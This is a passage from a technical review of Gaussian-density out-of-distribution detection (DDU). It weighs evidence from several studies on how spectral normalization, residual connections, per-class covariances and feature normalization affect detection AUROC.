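| CIFAR-100 | 86.55 | 88.96 | 90.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 86.78 | 89.23 | 90.62 |

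Between 36% and 45% of the gap is between the two residual networks, so shortcuts can't explain that part. The remaining 2.4 to 4.4 points are a more plausible upper estimate of what shortcuts contribute, but still a rough one, because the networks come from different groups and ResNet-18 is still the more accurate classifier.

### Which combinations each experiment includes

To separate the effects of residual connections and SN, an experiment needs to test a plain network and a residual network, each with and without SN. The two networks should also have the same depth and width. Only the CIFAR experiments above test all four combinations, and their plain and residual architectures aren't matched.

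Two later studies vary the parts within one architecture: *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Bertrand Charpentier, Chenxiang Zhang and Stephan Günnemann) and *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Martin Gillis and colleagues, July 2026). Each omits one arm of the comparison, and neither uses DDU's Gaussian density.

| Experiment | Plain | Plain, SN | Residual | Residual, SN | Matched depth and width | Score |
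|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR ablation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | Gaussian density |
| Dirty-MNIST | yes | – | – | yes | no | Gaussian density |
| ImageNet | yes | – | – | yes | no | Gaussian density |
| Two moons | yes | – | – | yes | yes | Gaussian density |
| Charpentier and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | Learned density or Gaussian process |
| Gillis and colleagues | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | Disagreement or certificate norm |

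### Dirty-MNIST

The opening figure of the DDU paper compares LeNet (a small early network for recognising digits), VGG-16, and a ResNet-18 with SN. All three were trained on Dirty-MNIST, and the OOD data are Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes.

| Network | Residual connections | SN | Softmax entropy | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | no | no | 84.23 | 71.41 |
| VGG-16 | no | no | 84.04 | 89.01 |
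| ResNet-18 | yes | yes | 83.01 | 99.91 |

The ResNet-18's density score is almost perfect, while the softmax scores of the three networks barely differ. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that density needs a feature extractor that is both sensitive and smooth. But the comparison doesn't include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalization, so it can't show whether both properties are necessary.

The ablation by Jimenez and Katzfuss comes close to providing this comparison. Their ResNet-18 had a density AUROC of 0.99 on the same pair of datasets with and without SN. Since that figure is rounded, the network without SN scored at least 98.5%, which is about 9.5 points above VGG-16. The change of architecture therefore seems to account for nearly all of the 10.9-point gap between VGG-16 and DDU's ResNet-18, and SN for very little of it.

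This difference still can't be attributed to the shortcuts. Moving from LeNet to VGG-16 raises the density score by 17.6 points, and neither network has shortcuts or SN, so other features of an architecture can matter at least as much. LeNet's result is also unstable. It was 81.27% in the first version of the paper, almost ten points higher than in the published version, while the ResNet-18 result hardly changed.

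The same arm is missing from an experiment on active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses the images that a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and let each model choose from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A good score should favour clear digits of an unfamiliar kind, because the model learns little from ambiguous ones. The ResNet-18 with SN, choosing by density, reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. VGG-16, also choosing by density, did significantly worse. An ordinary ResNet-18 peaked at about 50%, but it chose by softmax entropy, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing by density would have needed SN.

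### ImageNet

For models trained on ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues compare VGG-16 with two residual networks and use ImageNet-O as the OOD data. An earlier version of the paper gives these AUROCs:

| Network | Test accuracy | Softmax entropy | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.48% | 50.51 | 51.73 ± 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, DDU | 74.8% | 50.65 | 59.44 ± 0.15 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, DDU | 76.75% | 50.44 | 63.15 ± 0.18 |

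Here the density score is barely better than chance in VGG-16 and clearly better in both residual networks. The accuracies are also closer together than on CIFAR-100, so they are a less convincing explanation for the gap. But there is no density score for a residual network without SN, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from SN, the residual connections or other differences.

The residual results also changed a lot between versions. In the published paper, density AUROC rose from 59.44% to 71.29% for ResNet-50 and from 63.15% to 73.12% for Wide-ResNet-50-2. ResNet-50's increase of almost 12 points is larger than its original 7.7-point lead over VGG-16. ResNet-50's softmax entropy result rose by less than a point, to 51.42%, which suggests that the change mainly affected the density score.

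The Gaussian fit is a plausible cause of this change. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, which is fewer than the number of features in ResNet-50, so the fit again needs a correction such as jitter, and the size of that correction could easily move the result by several points. Whatever the cause, an unexplained change this large makes it unsafe to attribute an eight-point gap to residual connections.

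### Two moons

The points in the two-moons dataset form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class. Mukhoti and colleagues generated 2,000 points with a little noise and trained two networks on them, each with four fully connected layers of 128 units. One had residual connections and SN, and the other had neither. For each network, they fitted the class Gaussians and plotted the density over the plane.

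In the residual network with SN, the density is high on the crescents and low everywhere else, as it ideally should be. In the plain network, the density does not follow the data well and is high in parts of the plane far from any training point.

The two networks have the same depth and width, so this comparison avoids the main problem with VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet, which differ in both. The task is also unusually favourable to the bi-Lipschitz argument. Each network maps two input dimensions to 128, so the theorem that no bi-Lipschitz map can reduce dimension doesn't apply. Distance in the plane is also a sensible measure of familiarity, unlike pixel distance between photographs.

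But the experiment changes both residual connections and spectral normalization at once. It shows that the combination helps on this dataset, but the result would look the same if either one were enough on its own. The result is also presented only as pictures, with no AUROC or measure of variation between runs. It is a little frustrating that the two missing combinations weren't tested, since training them would take minutes.

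### Removing only the shortcuts

Charpentier and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of residual connections. They trained one version of each network with its residual connections removed, one with them in place, and one with both residual connections and SN. The first two versions differ only in these connections. In the third, they applied SN to the batch-normalization layers as well as the convolutional and linear ones.

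They tested these versions with two uncertainty methods, NatPN and DUE. NatPN estimates the density of the features with a normalizing flow, a trainable invertible map that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. DUE replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process and measures uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions. Both methods train the scoring part together with the feature extractor, whereas DDU fits its Gaussians after training. NatPN is more similar to DDU than DUE is, because it also scores an input by the density of its features.

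Charpentier and colleagues' clearest test of collapse uses two classes of points, which form two clouds at the same height in a plane. Only the horizontal coordinate helps tell the classes apart, so a classifier can separate them without the vertical one, just as the toy extractor could drop its third input. They passed a grid of unrelated points through each trained network to see whether the vertical differences survived.

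The network with shortcuts alone kept the vertical differences. Adding SN with a loose cap changed almost nothing. Charpentier and colleagues therefore credit the residual connections with most of the reduction in collapse. They also trained a network to reconstruct its input from its features, which should reward it for keeping information. Without shortcuts, this network still collapsed the plane to a line.

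This is good evidence for the weaker claim that shortcuts preserve information by default. A residual branch can cancel its shortcut, as f(x) = −x does, but the toy networks did not learn to do this, even without a cap. The experiment is small, though, and the evidence is again plots from a few random starts.

The results on images are less clear. The experiments used a ResNet-18 for digits and CIFAR images and a Wide-ResNet for Camelyon, a collection of tissue slides, with five runs per setting. On the simpler tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, models with residual connections and SN detected OOD inputs as well as or better than the other versions. On CIFAR-100 and Camelyon, the combination brought no significant improvement, and the results varied between OOD sets. The caps, chosen on validation data, were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, so these experiments don't test a cap below 1 either.

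The results may be weaker partly because the networks compress their features to 64 numbers for CIFAR images and 16 for digits. Shortcuts earlier in the network can't restore what this final step removes. They may also preserve information that often doesn't help distinguish one collection of photographs from another.

Versions with shortcuts and SN preserved more of the input, but they tended to be less accurate at classifying altered images, such as digits in colours that never occurred in training. If a network discards colour, making a 7 red won't change its prediction. Detecting the unfamiliar colour requires keeping that information, which can make classification less accurate, so avoiding collapse is not always an improvement.

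### Adding SN first and a shortcut second

Gillis and colleagues started with a small plain network of three convolutional stages, added SN, and then added a residual connection. They trained each version ten times on five classes of CIFAR-10. The other five classes served as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data.

They scored the features in three ways. Two scores measure disagreement among 32 output layers. A penalty on either their weights or their activations keeps the layers from becoming too similar. The third score uses certificates, which are linear functions trained to return values near zero for familiar features. A large overall output suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC in percent and the change at each step in percentage points.

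| Score | OOD set | Plain | SN | SN and residual | Change from SN | Change from residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, weight penalty | Other classes | 63.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Disagreement, weight penalty | SVHN | 67.6 | 64.1 | 73.7 | −3.5 | +9.6 |
| Disagreement, activation penalty | Other classes | 57.7 | 59.3 | 63.2 | +1.6 | +3.9 |
| Disagreement, activation penalty | SVHN | 54.4 | 57.6 | 62.8 | +3.2 | +5.2 |
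| Certificate norm | Other classes | 45.6 | 47.3 | 50.5 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Certificate norm | SVHN | 30.5 | 31.5 | 20.2 | +1.0 | −11.3 |

The residual connection changed the AUROC more than SN did in every row, and always raised it for the disagreement scores. On SVHN, SN sometimes raised the AUROC for these scores and sometimes lowered it. These results agree with Mukhoti and colleagues' suggestion, and they come from a network whose basic design stayed the same.

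These results may not apply to DDU. The certificate norm ranks SVHN images as more familiar than the training classes, and the residual connection made this error much worse. Gillis and colleagues attribute such failures to the length of the feature vectors, which directly affects the norm. By contrast, a Gaussian density fitted to each network's features adjusts to their overall scale, so its detection might have improved or stayed the same where the certificate norm's got worse.

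The residual connection also made the network a better classifier. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.1% with SN, and then to 84.0% with the residual connection. Gillis and colleagues think that feature quality matters more for detection than bi-Lipschitz constraints do, and the larger gain from the residual connection fits that view. The connection may have helped detection by making the network easier to train, and may have preserved no more of the input than a better plain network would.

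The comparison doesn't include a network with a residual connection but no SN. According to the bi-Lipschitz argument, the shortcut should help less in that network than in one with SN, because nothing limits how far the residual branch can cancel it. Results from Charpentier and colleagues' toy networks suggest that the shortcut would help nearly as much without SN.

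## Whether preserved distances explain the gain

SN improved detection for some pairs of datasets, most consistently CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but this does not show that the bi-Lipschitz argument is right. SN also constrains the weights, much as weight decay does, and that alone could produce better features. Experimenters have to measure distances in trained networks and compare SN with another regularizer to tell the two effects apart.

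### Three conditions for accepting the explanation

According to the argument, SN makes a network preserve distances better, and better preservation improves detection. Three findings together would make a good case for this:

1. SN raises distance preservation, as measured in trained networks.
2. Among networks of similar accuracy, those that preserve distances better also detect unfamiliar inputs better.
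3. A regularizer that leaves distance preservation unchanged does not produce the same gain.

If spectral normalization did not change the measured distances, its benefit would have to come from something else. Better distance preservation would also be only a side effect if detection did not improve with it.

Accuracy matters because a constraint can change the overall quality of the features. Gillis and colleagues had this problem with networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. This training makes a network smoother but also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so they could not separate the two effects. They therefore went on to add SN to a fixed architecture.

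### A three-arm experiment on tabular data

An August 2026 study by Frieder Wizgall, Georg Tirpitz and colleagues, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, comes closest to testing all three conditions. Its networks predict a number from a row of a table. The inputs come from 13 real datasets, but the target values come from a known random process, so Wizgall and colleagues could calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be at each input.

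They used two versions of this true uncertainty, the posterior variance and the posterior risk. The variance is the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the training data. The risk adds the squared gap between the network's prediction and the average of those functions. They judged each method by the Spearman correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true values. This correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

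They trained eight uncertainty methods in three arms:

- **Plain:** the ordinary tuned network, without SN.
- **SN:** a cap between 0.5 and 3 on every layer of the feature extractor.
- **WD:** no SN, but weight decay between 0.01 and 1. The usual range ends at 0.01.

They tuned the other settings separately in each arm. Each method had 195 runs per arm, covering the 13 datasets, three kinds of random process and five seeds.

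These networks suit the bi-Lipschitz argument much better than DDU's do. They have at most four residual blocks and no batch normalization. Their hidden layers have at least 32 units, so they don't have to reduce the dimension of inputs such as the eleven chemical and physical measurements of a wine. The proof still doesn't quite cover them, because each block applies a ReLU after the addition and the cap can exceed 1.

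To measure how well a network preserves local distances, Wizgall and colleagues drew 20,000 random pairs of test inputs and kept the closest quarter. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the distance separating the two inputs in each pair and the distance separating their feature vectors. The correlation equals 1 if the pairs have the same distance ranking in both spaces, and it falls if the network rearranges or collapses neighbourhoods. Unlike K_L and K_U, it describes typical pairs and ignores overall scale, so a network that shrank every distance a thousandfold would still score 1.

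The table shows changes relative to the plain network. The last two columns show prediction error as a fraction of the plain network's error.

| Method | Risk, SN | Risk, WD | Variance, SN | Variance, WD | Preservation, SN | Preservation, WD | Error, SN | Error, WD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN-Lap | +0.103 | +0.049 | +0.077 | +0.033 | +0.172 | +0.021 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| NN-FSP | +0.108 | +0.046 | +0.092 | +0.041 | +0.155 | −0.013 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
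| NN-DEUP | +0.108 | +0.020 | +0.258 | +0.023 | +0.345 | +0.012 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| NN-EDL | +0.109 | +0.023 | +0.154 | +0.035 | +0.184 | −0.024 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| NN-SWAG | −0.080 | −0.016 | −0.135 | −0.012 | +0.237 | +0.041 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.002 | −0.023 | +0.244 | +0.045 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.021 | −0.025 | +0.179 | +0.025 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
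| Bagging | −0.026 | −0.035 | −0.065 | −0.060 | +0.150 | −0.029 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| All eight | +0.040 | +0.008 | +0.045 | +0.001 | +0.208 | +0.010 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Spectral normalization raised distance preservation for every method, and weight decay barely changed it. This is good evidence for the first condition, at least in small networks.

Preserving distances better did not always improve uncertainty estimates. Dropout, ensembles and bagging measure disagreement between several predictions, and their correlations with posterior risk changed by only −0.01, +0.00 and −0.03. NN-SWAG, which samples many versions of the weights from near the end of training, became clearly worse. Only NN-Lap, NN-FSP, NN-DEUP and NN-EDL improved, and they compute uncertainty from a single network's features, as DDU does.

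Weight decay produced at most about half of SN's gain for these four methods, which seems to meet the third condition. But weight decay was a weaker regularizer in practice, cutting prediction error by 17% on average, compared with 43% for SN. A control that matched SN's improvement in accuracy might have produced more of the gain.

### The regression

Wizgall and colleagues addressed this problem by fitting a regression for each method to the changes in both arms:

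Δρ = β_pres Δpres + β_fit Δlog(error) + β_SN [SN arm] + β_depth Δdepth + dataset effect + noise

Here Δρ is the change in the correlation with the true uncertainty, and Δpres is the change in preservation. The term in square brackets is 1 for the SN arm and 0 for weight decay. If SN works by preserving distances, β_pres should be positive and β_SN should be near zero, because the change in preservation would already account for the gain. If SN works by improving accuracy, β_fit should be clearly negative and its term should account for the gain.

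The results below are for the correlation with posterior variance. Coefficients are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets where the study gives them.

| Method | Preservation, β_pres | Error, β_fit | SN itself, β_SN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN-Lap | +0.40 [0.20, 0.52] | −0.30 | −0.00 [−0.18, 0.20] |
| NN-FSP | +0.51 [0.22, 0.78] | −0.26 | −0.08 [−0.27, 0.14] |
| All eight | +0.15 [0.05, 0.25] | −0.08 [−0.17, 0.02] | +0.01 [−0.09, 0.09] |

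For NN-Lap and NN-FSP, distance preservation explains much of the gain and accuracy explains a smaller part. Across all eight methods, SN's advantage fell from 0.11 to almost zero when the regression included preservation and accuracy.

SN changed preservation far more than weight decay did, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of SN from that of preservation. Wizgall and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within the SN arm alone. At equal changes in accuracy, a rise in preservation one standard deviation larger went with a gain 0.44 standard deviations larger for NN-Lap and 0.64 larger for NN-FSP. The interval for NN-Lap, 0.03 to 0.69, only just excludes zero.

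NN-DEUP and NN-EDL showed no such relation. NN-DEUP had the largest average rise in preservation and the largest average gain in tracking posterior variance, but its runs with larger rises did not have larger gains. SN can therefore improve an uncertainty estimate for reasons that this measure of preservation doesn't capture.

Results across network depths give this explanation some further support. Deeper plain networks preserved distances less well, with a correlation of −0.57 between depth and preservation across the eight methods, and SN improved preservation more in deeper networks. For NN-Lap, NN-FSP and NN-DEUP, the gain in tracking posterior variance also grew with depth. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that SN could matter even more in larger networks. This is plausible, but the trend may not hold for DDU's Wide-ResNet, which also has batch normalization and downsampling.

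The tuning procedure is the main weakness of this evidence. It selected deeper networks with SN, averaging 2.6 residual blocks for NN-FSP compared with 1.4 without. The regression adjusts for depth and accuracy, but the networks with and without SN can also differ in width, learning rate and training length, any of which might affect both distance preservation and uncertainty.

### A close relative of the density score

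None of the eight methods scores inputs by the density of their features. NN-Lap comes closest. It treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain and calculates how much this uncertainty changes the prediction. If h is the feature vector and φ is h with a 1 appended, the resulting variance is

φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ = τI + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ / v_i

The sum runs over the training inputs, v_i is the estimated noise at each one, and τ is the strength of the prior. If the noise is the same value v everywhere and τ is negligible, this simplifies to

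v [1/n + (h − h̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − h̄)]

where n is the number of training inputs, h̄ is their mean feature vector and S is n − 1 times their covariance. The result grows exactly as the density of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features falls. So in this special case NN-Lap ranks inputs in the same order as a Gaussian density score with one Gaussian instead of one per class. The noise varied in the actual experiment, so the match is only approximate, but it makes the NN-Lap results more relevant to DDU than the others.

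Wizgall and colleagues also tested OOD detection, with white wines as the training data and red wines as the unfamiliar inputs. SN raised the AUROC from 93.3% to 98.2% for NN-Lap and from 95.0% to 97.6% for NN-FSP. These gains are large, but a single Gaussian fitted to the raw measurements also reached 98.2%. Without SN, the network made the wines harder to separate than they were in the raw data, and SN prevented this. The result fits the bi-Lipschitz argument for SN, in a task where input distance is already an excellent guide to familiarity.

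### Sweeps over the coefficient

If preserved distances explain SN's benefit for images, a tighter cap should improve both preservation and detection until it harms accuracy. Smith and colleagues measured preservation, detection and accuracy in Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with five seeds per setting. The feature movement in the table comes from their search for collapse, and higher values mean the features were harder to keep in place.

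| SN coefficient c | Test accuracy | Feature movement | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.54 | 0.89 | 93.47 ± 2.81 | 86.92 ± 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 94.64 | 0.87 | 91.66 ± 1.12 | 86.75 ± 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 94.85 | 0.92 | 93.27 ± 2.63 | 87.28 ± 0.64 |
| 3 | 95.75 | 0.75 | 94.07 ± 0.70 | 89.74 ± 0.55 |
| 6 | 95.54 | 0.71 | 92.97 ± 2.47 | 89.22 ± 0.52 |
| No SN | 95.49 | 0.67 | 95.64 ± 1.58 | 90.16 ± 0.56 |

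The networks without SN have the lowest feature movement and the highest AUROC on both OOD sets. On CIFAR-100, their AUROC is 3.24 points higher than that of the networks with c = 0.9, a difference of over three times the combined error. Across the six settings, the Spearman correlation between feature movement and AUROC is −0.71 for CIFAR-100 and −0.37 for SVHN. Both correlations should be positive if the argument is correct.

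Lower accuracy may explain why the tightest caps do badly, but not why c = 3 fails to improve on no SN, since the c = 3 networks are slightly more accurate. On SVHN, c = 3 scores 1.57 points lower than no SN, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues found a gain of 1.78 points. Both SVHN differences in this sweep are within its errors, so the sweep neither contradicts nor supports the original gain.

Smith and colleagues don't specify the uncertainty score in their results table, and it may not be a Gaussian density. Feature movement also depends on the overall scale of the features. These are good reasons not to treat the sweep as a refutation. Still, the sweep includes caps below 1, which the DDU ablations lack, and detection of CIFAR-100 images was worst at those caps.

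The results were slightly more favourable for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as the OOD data. AUROC was 98.75% at c = 0.9 and 98.28% without SN, even though the tighter cap lowered accuracy. That difference is also within the errors.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Janis Postels, Mattia Segu and colleagues varied how strongly several methods were constrained. For DDU and SNGP, they list SN coefficients from 1 to 15. They trained on handwritten digits and used characters from other alphabets and pictures of clothes as OOD data. They found that detection by methods based on SN did not depend on the strength of the constraint.

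They also measured how well uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on rotated digits. The Spearman correlation between this separation and the strength of the constraint was −0.43 for DDU and +0.61 for SNGP. Both methods use SN, but a tighter constraint went with better separation for one and worse for the other. If each correlation is based on the eleven listed coefficients, one at least as strong as DDU's would arise by chance about one time in five.

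Two features of this sweep weaken it as evidence against the bi-Lipschitz argument. Postels and colleagues describe the feature extractor as three hidden layers of 100 units and mention no residual connections. Under that argument, SN should not help a network without them. The sweep also includes no coefficients below 1.

### Preservation on average

Defenders of the argument can reply that the density score doesn't need a guarantee for every pair of images. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the longer paper on SNGP, calls strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable". Its stated aim is approximate preservation, with a looser cap.

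This is a strong reply to the theorem about reducing dimension, because the theorem allows ordinary photographs to stay apart. A suitably scaled random linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features would typically change the distance between two given images by only about 3%. A network can therefore fail the bi-Lipschitz condition and still preserve nearly all the distances between ordinary photographs.

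The tabular experiment supports this reply, since SN improved an average, local measure of distance preservation even though the networks had no worst-case guarantee. The evidence that SN improves preservation in image networks is much weaker. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Smith and colleagues trained, the residual branches reduced the distances between blurred images with or without SN.

Their handwritten-digit networks did show a difference. In one early block, the branch reduced these distances for every pair when the cap was below 1, but for only 69% of pairs at c = 3 and 60% without SN, both with errors of about 30 percentage points. A cap below 1 therefore had a clear effect, but c = 3, the cap DDU uses, was indistinguishable from no cap.

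Smith and colleagues also tracked this property during training on CIFAR-10. Networks with caps above 1 violated it early but mostly satisfied it by the end. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this, but if ordinary training is enough to preserve distances, the reply defends distance preservation without showing that SN contributes much to it.

A related defence is that a nominal cap of c = 3 could be effectively below 1 if batch normalization shrank distances enough. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the original SNGP paper, points out that dropout and batch normalization also rescale a branch's Lipschitz constant, so c has to be tuned. But van Amersfoort and colleagues found that most batch-normalization channels in their Wide-ResNets stretched distances, which would make the effective cap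 looser.

### The choice of distance

Another reply is that pixel distance is the wrong measure. The 2020 SNGP paper relates distances between features to distances in input space, while the 2022 version relates them to a suitable distance on the data manifold (the set of realistic inputs), such as how similar two sentences are in meaning. Jimenez and Katzfuss similarly require that two inputs at a positive distance differ in meaning. Under such a definition, a good network could ignore a change of background and still preserve distances.

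Postels and colleagues similarly suspect that their results were weak because Euclidean distance has little meaning for images, so preserving it more strictly doesn't help. They also tested MIR, which trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features and doesn't depend on any choice of distance. With MIR, stronger regularization did correlate with better uncertainty estimates on the rotated digits (Spearman coefficient 0.96).

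MIR also fits one Gaussian per class to the features, so it is a useful comparison for DDU. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, MIR reached an AUROC of 91.6% on SVHN and 84.0% on CIFAR-100, while DDU reached 66.3% and 63.8%. Their accuracies were almost the same. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the two tied at 80.9% on SVHN, and DDU scored higher on CIFAR-10, at 76.4% against 66.3%. The methods used different training settings, and DDU's 66.3% on SVHN is over 30 points below its original result, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either can do at its best. It shows that a network can produce good density scores without SN if something else leads it to keep information about the input.

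The wine experiment shows why the choice of distance matters. Wizgall and colleagues selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, leaving an average of 134 of each. NN-Lap with SN then reached an AUROC of only 58.0%. This was better than the 42.4% without SN, but an ordinary ensemble reached 66.6%, and a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of wine apart reached 95.4%. The matched wines still differed in their combinations of measurements, but they could no longer be told apart by their distance from the training data.

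However, the proof carries over to a distance based on meaning only if each branch also has a small Lipschitz constant with respect to that distance. SN doesn't ensure this, since it caps only how far a layer can stretch Euclidean distances. A branch could satisfy that cap and still bring images of a frog and a toad together, because the pixels that distinguish them may contribute very little to the Euclidean distance.

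The reply is testable if experimenters choose the distance before they look at the detection results. They could use people's judgements of how similar two photographs are, and check whether SN makes feature distances match those judgements more closely. A Wide-ResNet experiment with plain, SN and weight-decay arms could measure this match, and the match with pixel distances, and relate both to the AUROC of the Gaussian density score. If experimenters instead define the distance as whatever a successful detector preserves, no result could contradict the explanation, and it no longer predicts that SN should help.

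## What training and the covariance choice contribute

SN is one of several choices that affect the features and how well Gaussians fit them. Mukhoti and colleagues varied two others on Wide-ResNet-28-10: the output layer used in training, and whether the classes share one covariance matrix. They used the same datasets and measure as in their ablation of SN, so the effects are on the same scale. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, from switching to the option that DDU uses.

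| Trained on | OOD set | Adding SN | Softmax layer instead of SNGP's | One covariance per class instead of one shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | +1.78 | +1.39 | −0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | +0.40 | +1.37 | +8.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | +0.45 | +0.77 | +8.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −0.01 | +0.19 | −5.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | +5.00 | +3.51 | +14.27 |

The covariance choice changes the AUROC by an average of 7.4 points in absolute value, compared with 1.5 for SN and 1.4 for the output layer. Every network behind the last two columns has SN, so these columns show how much the other choices matter when SN is present. Fewer experiments remove SN, and only those can show whether another choice can replace it.

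### Gaussians on SNGP features

SNGP also combines SN with residual connections, but its output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. The class-wise Gaussians do worse on SNGP's features than on those of softmax networks with SN, as the original ablation showed. On the three near-OOD pairs, the differences are 6 to 10 times their combined errors. The two SVHN differences could be due to chance.

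The Gaussian fit on these features still scored higher than SNGP's own uncertainty estimate in four of the five pairs, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. In the fifth pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 1.2 points lower.

One possible reason for the gap is that training with a linear softmax layer encourages the network to gather each class in one compact group, which a single Gaussian describes well. SNGP's output layer can form curved boundaries, so a class may spread over an irregular region without lowering accuracy. SNGP's weaker classification may also contribute on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues tested two other residual networks on that dataset, and SNGP's accuracy was 4.5 points below DDU's with ResNet-50 and 2.7 points below with ResNet-110. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were almost equal. SNGP's different training settings may matter too.

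### One covariance matrix or one per class

With a shared covariance, every class keeps its own mean μ_c, but all classes use the weighted average of the class covariances:

Σ = Σ_c (n_c/N) Σ_c

The class Gaussians then all have the same shape and differ only in position. An older detection method scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), which gives nearly the same ranking as the density with a shared covariance. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two fits on networks with SN:

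| Network | Trained on | OOD set | Shared covariance | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.41 ± 0.09 | 97.86 ± 0.19 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.90 ± 0.23 | 91.34 ± 0.04 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 82.48 ± 0.25 | 91.07 ± 0.05 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.53 ± 0.62 | 87.53 ± 0.62 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 68.86 ± 0.13 | 83.13 ± 0.06 |
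| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 64.19 ± 0.23 | 73.12 ± 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 61.68 ± 0.14 | 71.29 ± 0.08 |

Separate covariances are much better on the near-OOD pairs and on ImageNet-O, and worse on SVHN.

The toy example from the first section shows how separate covariances can help with near-OOD inputs. In the second feature, class A has a variance of 1 and class B has a variance of 4, so the shared covariance has 2.5. The feature vectors (−2, 3) and (2, 3) each lie 3 units from the centre of a class, and the shared fit gives them the same density. With separate covariances, the density is about 15 times lower at (−2, 3) than at (2, 3), because members of class A are rarely that far from their centre in this direction, which is common in class B. Similarly, a photograph of a bus may land close to the trucks but differ from them in a direction where trucks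 hardly vary and birds vary a lot, and a shared covariance would treat this difference as normal.

The losses on SVHN could come from fitting each separate covariance to far fewer images. The shared matrix uses all 50,000 training images, while each class matrix uses 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and only 500 on CIFAR-100, too few to measure the spread in all 640 directions. SVHN's house numbers probably differ from every class in directions where no class varies much, and the shared fit measures those directions more reliably. The loss on SVHN grows from 0.55 points with 5,000 images per class to 5.00 with 500, which fits this explanation.

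The other cost comes from the normalising term of the Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the log density for class c is

log q(z|c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det Σ_c

The second term is the same for every class when the classes share a covariance, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it can be large when each class has its own. Suppose one class has 10% more variance than another in each of the 640 directions. Its familiar images then have a log density about 30 lower (½ × 640 × log 1.1), while log densities within a class typically vary by about 18 around their average. An unfamiliar image near a compact class can therefore score as more familiar than an ordinary member of a diffuse class.

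On near-OOD data, separate covariances are clearly worth using despite these drawbacks. They improve detection about 20 times as much as SN does for the two near pairs with CIFAR-10 as the training set, and almost three times as much for CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a network with SN and a shared covariance reaches only 82.90%, compared with 90.94% for a network with separate covariances and no SN, and 89.39% for softmax entropy without SN.

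This weakens one of the arguments for SN. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis method needed extra help, such as altered inputs, features from several layers and tuning on OOD examples, because it did not constrain the features. Their own results suggest that the cause was instead its shared covariance, at least for near-OOD data, where a shared covariance did badly even on constrained features. On SVHN, a shared covariance did better than DDU, so it is hard to say which covariance is best without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. These results also do not show whether SN would help a shared covariance more or less than separate ones, because the comparison has no arm without SN.

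### Normalizing feature length during training

The way a network trains can change its features without any constraint on its weights. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a single step to the DDU networks. Before the final layer, they divided each feature vector by its length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

L2 normalization scales each feature vector to unit length, so the classifier receives only its direction and the network cannot lower its loss by making the features longer. Haas and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the normalized features, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, SVHN as the out-of-distribution (OOD) set and 15 random seeds.

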